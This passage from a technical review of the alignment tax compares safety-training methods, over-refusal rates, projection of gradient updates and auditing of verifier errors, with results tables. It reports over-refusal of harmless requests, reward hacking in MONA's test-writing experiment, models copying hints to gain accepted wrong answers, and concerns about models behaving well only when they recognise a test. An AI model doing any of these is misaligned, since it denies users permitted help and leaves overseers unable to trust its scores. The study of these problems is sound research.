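| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and eliminated about half of the harmful answers.

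The loss of accuracy from safety training varied between models. On the science questions, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 15 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and only 1 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did so little damage here because a related DeepSeek model had written its answers, so the training text resembled what the model already produced. But SafeChain made this model only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers rising from 29.5% to 30.5%.

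DirectRefusal may have taught the models to think briefly about everything. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning improved the trade-off, so brevity may not be the whole cause. *Safety Tax* also uses the model before any further fine-tuning as its baseline, so fine-tuning on any narrow dataset, even a harmless one, might have caused some of the loss.

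### One method, two models, different losses

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, and reports that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. Results in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* do not fit the claim that the loss is inevitable. Its adapter lets users vary the strength of alignment after training. At strength 0 the model behaves as it did before training on human-value preferences, at 1 it behaves as trained, and higher strengths exaggerate the change. The earlier comparison of Qwen's scores used strengths 0 and 2, and the table adds the GSM8K scores at the strengths between them.

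| Alignment strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |

With the same method and preference data, Qwen's accuracy fell at every step, while Llama's rose by almost 4 points before it fell. Qwen started out much better at mathematics, so it had more accuracy to lose, but the paper does not test whether this explains the difference.

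Another loss in the same experiments has a clearer cause. In two-question conversations, stronger alignment raised Qwen's score on the first question from 7.4 to 8.5 out of 10 but lowered its score on the second from 7.0 to 5.6. The preference data contained only single questions and answers. In a further run, the model received extra training on longer conversations before the preference training, and its second-question score at full alignment strength was then 7.1. Most of the loss therefore came from the lack of longer conversations in the data, not from the values the data taught.

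### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers test whether a model has become too reluctant to answer by giving it harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Mathematics tests don't measure this over-refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The table shows refusals averaged over three sets of harmless requests and safe responses averaged over two sets of harmful ones.

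| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| R1-Act | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |

Safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, but not in any fixed proportion. R1-Act, for instance, was less safe than STAR-1 and also refused more harmless requests. SAVeR² added harmless examples to its training and rewarded the model for concluding that these requests were harmless and then answering them well. This more than halved its over-refusal rate and lowered its safety score by 3 points, but the over-refusal rate was still almost five times that of the starting model. The over-refusal test sets consist of requests chosen to look suspicious,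 so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table shows.

### Safety updates that avoid other skills

Several methods of 2026 restrict the direction of each safety update. If the gradient for safety, $s$, points partly against the gradient for reasoning, $r$, a safety step makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde s=s-\frac{\min(0,\langle s,r\rangle)}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

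The inner product $\langle s,r\rangle$ is negative when the two directions conflict. Suppose a model has only two weights and reasoning improves fastest along $(1,0)$. A safety step of $(-1,2)$ would harm reasoning, so the formula changes it to $(0,2)$. A safety step of $(1,2)$ would help reasoning, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule that removes everything along the protected directions, whether it would hurt or help, so both steps in the example become $(0,2)$. They estimate the protected directions from 100 to 200 examples of each skill and update the estimates regularly, because the directions change as the model trains. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar projection to reinforcement learning. It reports no loss of accuracy in mathematics,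 programming or instruction following, using only 40% of a public safety dataset. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* describes another approach, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

The next table averages the scores that Sun, Zhang and colleagues published for four safety tests and six general tests. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

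| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: general | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Llama 3.1 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection reduced the loss of general skill from 5.1 to 1.9 points on Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 on Llama, with almost no change in safety. Weight averaging and extra general data preserved about as much general skill but lowered safety by 7 to 15 points. But the table includes only one averaging ratio, so it does not show the whole trade-off curve that Lin and colleagues measured.

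Some losses remained large even with projection. On a test of following exact instructions, such as writing a required number of words, Llama's score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary safety training and to 57.7 with projection. The paper's summary figure obscures this because it averages percentage changes, so Llama's rise from 1.9 to 3.3 on a difficult test of facts counts for more than its rise from 57 to 94 on a test of resistance to harmful requests.

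Projection also protects only the skills that developers include. Training Qwen with DPO alone lowered its score on the test of facts from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting a direction estimated from examples of helpfulness raised the score only to 1.9, while protecting one estimated from examples of truthfulness raised it to 3.2.

Sun, Liu and colleagues write that their projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge mostly support this. The average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion model, and rose from 73.3 to 73.8 for the 14-billion model. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, they report only a general-knowledge score, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

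The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 with projection and to 32.5 without it. Projection therefore recovered only about 1 of the 7 points lost on that test, though it recovered the whole loss in mathematics. The published safety scores for this model match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so the model that kept nearly all its measured capability was the one that refused 48% of harmless requests.

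### Replacing 5% of the training data

The most detailed evidence of a gain comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations would improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. A language model wrote the conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields that included medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

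They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline received only ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other model, conversations about the beneficial traits replaced 5% of that data. This baseline is demanding because it includes whatever the same computation would have achieved in ordinary training.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently of the trait data, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 evaluations were significantly better and three significantly worse. These evaluations measure such things as deception, reward hacking, and advice on physical and mental health, so they say little about general capability. The researchers tested that separately:

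| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| Software engineering | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, no score fell and two rose significantly, so the alignment tax was negative on these tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that the trait training did not sacrifice capability, and they do not explain the gains. The paper compares only one model of each kind, and it would take repeated training runs to tell how much of the difference comes from chance in training.

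Two further experiments examined where the better behaviour came from. In the first, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, so the conversations alone did not produce the effect. In the second, they used trait data only about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper gives no capability scores for either model, so it is unclear whether the trait rewards also caused the gains in science and programming.

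The trait-trained model refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where declining is sometimes the right response, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether refusals explained the better scores, the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still led on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of those evaluations measure the trained traits directly, and without them the average lead is 0.06. The lead almost disappears on one test of scheming and one of deception in the chain of thought.

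A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53, so artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit.

The better behaviour also partly persisted when prompts or further training pushed against it. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice. The trait-trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on harmful medical answers better than a comparison model did, but the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same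 effect.

### Acting earlier or rewarding less

*Alignment Pretraining* reports on a much earlier intervention, adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%, and average scores on capability tests fell by a few points at most. Later training weakened the effect on behaviour but did not eliminate it.

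In one experiment in *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so the measured reward rose while the programs got worse. Under the MONA method, a judge scored the tests as soon as the model wrote them, and whether the program later passed did not affect that score, so the model gained nothing by making the tests easy.

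MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training but more true reward. The restriction mainly removed strategies that the measured reward overrated, like a moderate KL penalty in the three-answer example, but it can also remove good ones. If an early step helps much later in a way the judge does not foresee, a model trained with MONA cannot learn that step from the result.

### The argument for a negative tax

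Some alignment researchers think that safety methods with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that they also improve capability, could become common. They point out that companies adopted RLHF because it made models more useful, and that the same training made dangerous answers rarer. They also cite results in which rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not only its final answer, improved both performance and safety.

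Their argument is partly strategic. Competition pushes companies towards more capable systems, whatever safety researchers advise. A safety method that also improves performance will spread without regulation or goodwill, because companies that don't use it will fall behind. Developers would still have to trade safety against performance at the margin, but better methods would give them better combinations to choose from.

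Critics object that the RLHF example combines training to answer questions, which makes the model more useful, with training to decline dangerous ones, which makes it slightly less useful. They argue that a fairer baseline would be a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone, which they expect to be at least as capable. Advocates accept that many techniques can improve either capability or safety. They are most interested in methods that are hard to use for capability without also improving safety.

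The alignment tax also depends on how else the money and computation could have been used. If a company could improve performance more by spending its alignment budget directly on capability, alignment has a positive tax even when it improves performance. The OpenAI experiment partly accounts for this because both models used the same computation, but it does not show that ordinary data was the best alternative use of the 5%.

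Another objection is that requiring an agent to serve a second goal cannot make it better at pursuing the first. This is true of a perfect optimiser, but not necessarily of a model that learns imperfectly from a flawed reward. Advocates reply that developers could make the welfare of others part of the agent's own goal, so that there is no competing second goal.

The most serious objections concern what it would prove if safety training improved capability (a negative tax). RLHF discourages behaviour that human raters recognise as bad, so it may hide some failures instead of removing them. A model could then score well on both safety and capability while its remaining faults became harder to find. Even if most safety methods improved today's models, dangerous advanced AI might still be easier to build than safe advanced AI, because the methods that much more powerful systems would need could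 still reduce capability.

### Costs that arise in deployment

A model can serve some people worse even if training did not reduce its capability. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This does not change what Fable 5 itself can do, so a capability test that never triggers the safeguards would show no loss. But people whose harmless requests trigger them get the weaker model's answers.

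Suppose safeguards redirect 1% of harmless requests to a weaker model, which answers 70% of them correctly, while the stronger model would have answered 90% correctly. Average accuracy on harmless requests falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the redirected requests falls by 20 points. If most of the redirected requests come from one profession, its members get most of the additional wrong answers.

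Other safety measures require extra time or memory. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that external filters delay each answer, and their projection method lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The adapter in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* doubles the memory needed for stored context and reduces the number of requests a server can handle. This overhead counts toward the alignment tax in Christiano's broad sense, but not in the narrower sense measured by test scores.

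Over-refusal has features of both kinds of performance loss. The model may still be able to answer, as it is when a safeguard redirects the request, but its tendency to refuse is in its weights. Developers can change a routing rule without retraining the model, but correcting over-refusal usually takes more training, as it did with SAVeR².

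## Can the right amount of caution be chosen in advance?

Almost every cautious method has a setting that controls how cautious it is, and the best setting depends on the true outcome, which the learner cannot observe. In the three-answer example, weakening the KL penalty from 1 to 0.5 more than halves the true reward but raises the proxy reward, so a developer who sees only the proxy would choose the weaker penalty. Theory sometimes gives a formula for the best setting, but the formula usually contains other unknowns, as with inference-time pessimism.

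### What published scores owe to trial runs

Offline reinforcement learning researchers can avoid the problem because their robots are simulated. They train policies with many settings, run each policy in the simulator and report the best. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers in the field report results this way. A hospital could not test policies like this without treating patients under every one.

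Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, used another group's hopper results to calculate the average return of the best policy a user would find by trying only a few, picked at random.

| Policies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | | |

Trying 30 settings raised CQL's return by 60%, and all of that gain came from trials in the simulator. Behaviour cloning had only three settings to try, yet it did best when up to four policies could be tested. It was also competitive on finance, energy management and industrial control tasks when few policies could be tested. Behaviour cloning is a very strict form of caution with little to tune, so the advantage of a milder form may depend on having enough trials to tune it.

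These figures assume that trying a policy reveals its average return. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, treated each trial as one noisy run and found that a few more trials can lead to a worse choice of policy. This happened because some "distractor" policies had a lower average return but a higher best run. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 80, and a distractor scores 100 on 40% of runs and 50 on the rest, for an average of 70. After one run of each, the distractor looks better 40% of the time. With five such distractors, at least one looks better 92% of the time.

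Settings also transferred poorly between tasks. Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. COMBO and two other model-based methods, whose developers had tested them mainly on simulated walking and running, never beat imitation on the six datasets for other tasks.

Adding more candidates does not solve the problem either. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* derives a lower bound on the expected loss from selection, and for a fixed budget of trials this bound grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred trials, each of ten policies can be tested ten times, but each of fifty only twice.

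### Ranking policies from the records alone

The alternative is to estimate each policy's return from the records. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 256 policies per task. It used fitted Q-evaluation, which holds a finished policy fixed, trains a new value network for it on the same records, and averages that network's value estimates for the starting situations.

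The policies came from imitation, from a method that imitates mainly the recorded actions with high estimated values, and from D4PG, which does nothing to keep its policy close to the data. For the first two methods, which stay near the data, the rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). For D4PG, it was low on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The value networks from the original training were even more misleading on those humanoid tasks, because they gave the highest estimates to D4PG's policies, which performed the worst.

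The less cautious a policy is, the more its estimated return tends to exceed its true return, so comparing estimates across levels of caution favours too little caution. Estimated returns can rank policies that all stay close to the data, but they are least reliable for deciding how close to stay.

A compromise is to use the estimates to pick a shortlist. When Paine and colleagues took the five policies with the highest estimates, the best of the five was often almost as good as the best of all the policies trained by the same cautious method. This requires real trials of only five policies instead of dozens. But the ranking can be badly wrong. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each of four standard estimators had a negative rank correlation with actual performance on at least one task.

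Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) says there is no apparent reason why choosing these should be easier than the original problem. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) designed a selection method without such settings and found it effective on tasks with a limited set of actions, such as Atari games. With continuous actions, poor value estimates hurt the method, and Zhang and Jiang had to combine it with ordinary policy evaluation.

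Simple rules of thumb take less effort. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which introduced a method with an adversarial model of the environment, tested the rule of choosing the setting whose value estimates were lowest and most stable at the end of training. It reports that tuning with real trials performed better. Low estimates suggest that overestimation is under control, but a bad policy also has low estimates.

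*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) reports the most promising results. The researchers train an ensemble of models of the environment, simulate a policy in each, and use the median return as their prediction. On simulated robots, the average error of this prediction was less than a quarter of fitted Q-evaluation's. Using the same approach to choose settings for existing algorithms worked about as well as tuning with real trials, or better. The spread of the simulated returns indicates how reliable the prediction is, provided that the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. In tests by COMBO's developers, they did not always differ there.

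### When reward rises while correctness falls

Language models trained on answers checked by a verifier face the same difficulty if the verifier is imperfect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer.

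Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, that share changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

Exact gradient ascent on the reward never lowers the acceptance rate $p$, but correctness can still fall. This happens when $p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$, where $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because the increase in that share then outweighs the gain from more acceptances. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70%. If the error share rises from 30% to 35%, accepted correct answers rise from 42% to 45.5% of all answers. If the error share rises from 30% to 50% instead, they fall to 35%, although the reward is the same in both cases.

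The error share grows when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0.$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which a change to the model's weights most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because accepted errors account for more of the training reward when they are more common.

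Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy that began with two thirds of its answers accepted. When 10% of those accepted answers were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. But with the starting error share fixed at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers changed whether correctness eventually fell, so the error share alone did not determine the outcome.

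### Why the verifier's record is not enough

Suppose a controller adjusts each training step using the whole record of training, including the prompts, answers, rewards, weights and gradients. It should make accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely. Moya and colleagues prove that no controller can guarantee this for every possible division of the accepted answers into right and wrong:

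1. Divide the accepted answers into groups A and B, and suppose the model sometimes gives answers from each.
2. Consider one case in which A is correct and B is wrong, and another in which A is wrong and B is correct.
3. The verifier accepts both groups in both cases, so the rewards, the record and the controller's adjustments are identical.
4. Success requires B to become less likely and A not to in the first case, and the reverse in the second. No single update does both.

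More data from the same verifier does not help, because the two records stay identical however long they grow. For the same reason, an alarm based on the record goes off equally often whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong.

The result covers KL penalties, since their strength and reference model carry no information about which accepted answers are correct. A penalty does limit change. If exact training starts at the reference model with acceptance $p_0$, the probability of an accepted error can move by at most

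$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

With $p_0=0.7$, $\beta$ must be 60 for this formula to keep the change below 5 percentage points. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is stronger than many penalties in the fine-tuning experiments, yet it gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. The penalty can also do harm if training has moved the model from errors towards correct answers, by pulling it back towards the errors.

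The theorem rules out a guarantee over all possible divisions, but a particular penalty may still work on a particular task. Knowledge of the task can also break the symmetry. For example, if a developer knows that any program that merely lists the expected test outputs is wrong, they can penalise such programs without further evidence.

### Auditing some of the answers

An audit shows whether one accepted answer is correct, which rules out every division that labels it differently. The simplest way to use audits is to adjust the weights to make the audited errors less likely. This may also suppress correct answers, because the same weights produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, much as projection methods protect a model's other skills during safety training. At that step, any probability the correction takes from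 errors goes to correct answers.

Accepted errors become less likely overall only if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards them. The main theorem also assumes that the audits cover every error the model gives. In practice, developers can audit each accepted answer with a known probability and weight the errors they find to compensate, so if they audit a quarter of the answers, each error they find counts four times. The resulting estimate is right on average but noisier than one from auditing every accepted answer.

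The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but at least one error elsewhere, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and wrong answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty. The table shows percentages of all answers to test prompts, averaged over five runs for each kind of training.

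| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | None | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Without audits, the reward rose to 99.4% and correctness fell almost to zero. Auditing an average of 72 of the 320 answers per run was enough to reverse this. The audits mattered much more than the projection, since the correction without projection ended slightly higher. Projection mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts reached 85% after five rounds with projection and 66% without.

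The test conditions favoured auditing, because the labels were exact and the model already answered correctly 30% of the time. An expert who misses the same mistakes as the verifier adds no information about them.

### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes that developers could predict the loss of capability before safety training begins. The theory concerns a model's internal representation, the list of $d$ numbers that one of its layers computes for an input. It assumes that safety increases along one direction in this space and a given capability along another, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. Training shifts the representation by at most a fixed distance $B$, which stands for the limit that a KL penalty imposes. If capability changes by $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

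$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

Young defines the tax rate for one capability as $\cos^2\alpha$. The table sets $B=1$ and compares several angles.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change when moving fully along the safety direction | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
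| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120° because it depends on the square of the cosine, which removes the sign. But safety training raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. The rate is the share of the safety gain lost by holding capability exactly constant, which is 13% at either angle. At 60°, though, nobody would want to hold capability constant, because letting it rise also increases the safety gain.

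Young makes the same mistake in calling a tax rate of 1 an unavoidable trade-off. That is true only at 180°, where each gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount. At 0°, the equation becomes $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Developers should therefore record $\cos\alpha$ itself, which they must calculate anyway before squaring it. With several capabilities, each needs its own signed value, since the same safety training may improve one and damage another.

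The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly by accident. If these accidental overlaps are random, the tax rate is about

$$\tau_0+\frac{m'}{d},$$

where $m'$ is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and $\tau_0$ comes from overlaps inherent in the tasks. With 100 unrelated capabilities, the accidental part falls from 0.1 at 1,000 dimensions to 0.01 at 10,000. It does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the model. Young's example of an inherent overlap is persuasive and manipulative writing, which both depend on understanding the reader's beliefs. To tell the two parts apart, developers could measure the rate for each capability across a family of models and see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

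Because the rate is squared, it doesn't distinguish gains from losses. Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, so a larger model should have smaller accidental gains as well as smaller accidental losses. The rate also cannot represent a loss that turns into a gain as models grow, as in Anthropic's 2022 results.

The theory is untested on language models. Young points to earlier experiments that fit it, but concedes that many other theories would fit them equally well. The theory covers only small changes and average behaviour, and it takes the safety direction as given. If that direction captures only a tendency to refuse, the calculation gives the performance lost to refusals.

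### What developers can measure first

Some useful quantities are available before full training or deployment, at very different prices.

| Quantity | Cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records of each action | A count | Whether the rare actions are good |
| Estimated return of a policy | An extra training run per policy | How policies far from the data compare with those near it |
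| Actual return of a policy | Real trials, with their risks | The average, if runs vary a lot |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | An expert's time for each audit | Errors that the expert also misses |
| Signed overlap of safety and capability | Labelled examples and measurements inside the model | Whether it predicts the result of training |

The Hill estimator can be computed from reward scores alone, whereas Yu and colleagues needed the correct answers to compare different strengths of their penalty.

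The number of answers developers need to audit also depends on how small a difference they want to detect. Suppose they compare two models trained with different penalty strengths, and about half the answers are correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in correctness at the usual 5% significance level, they need to check roughly 100 randomly chosen answers from each model. For a 2-point difference, they need about 9,800 from each.
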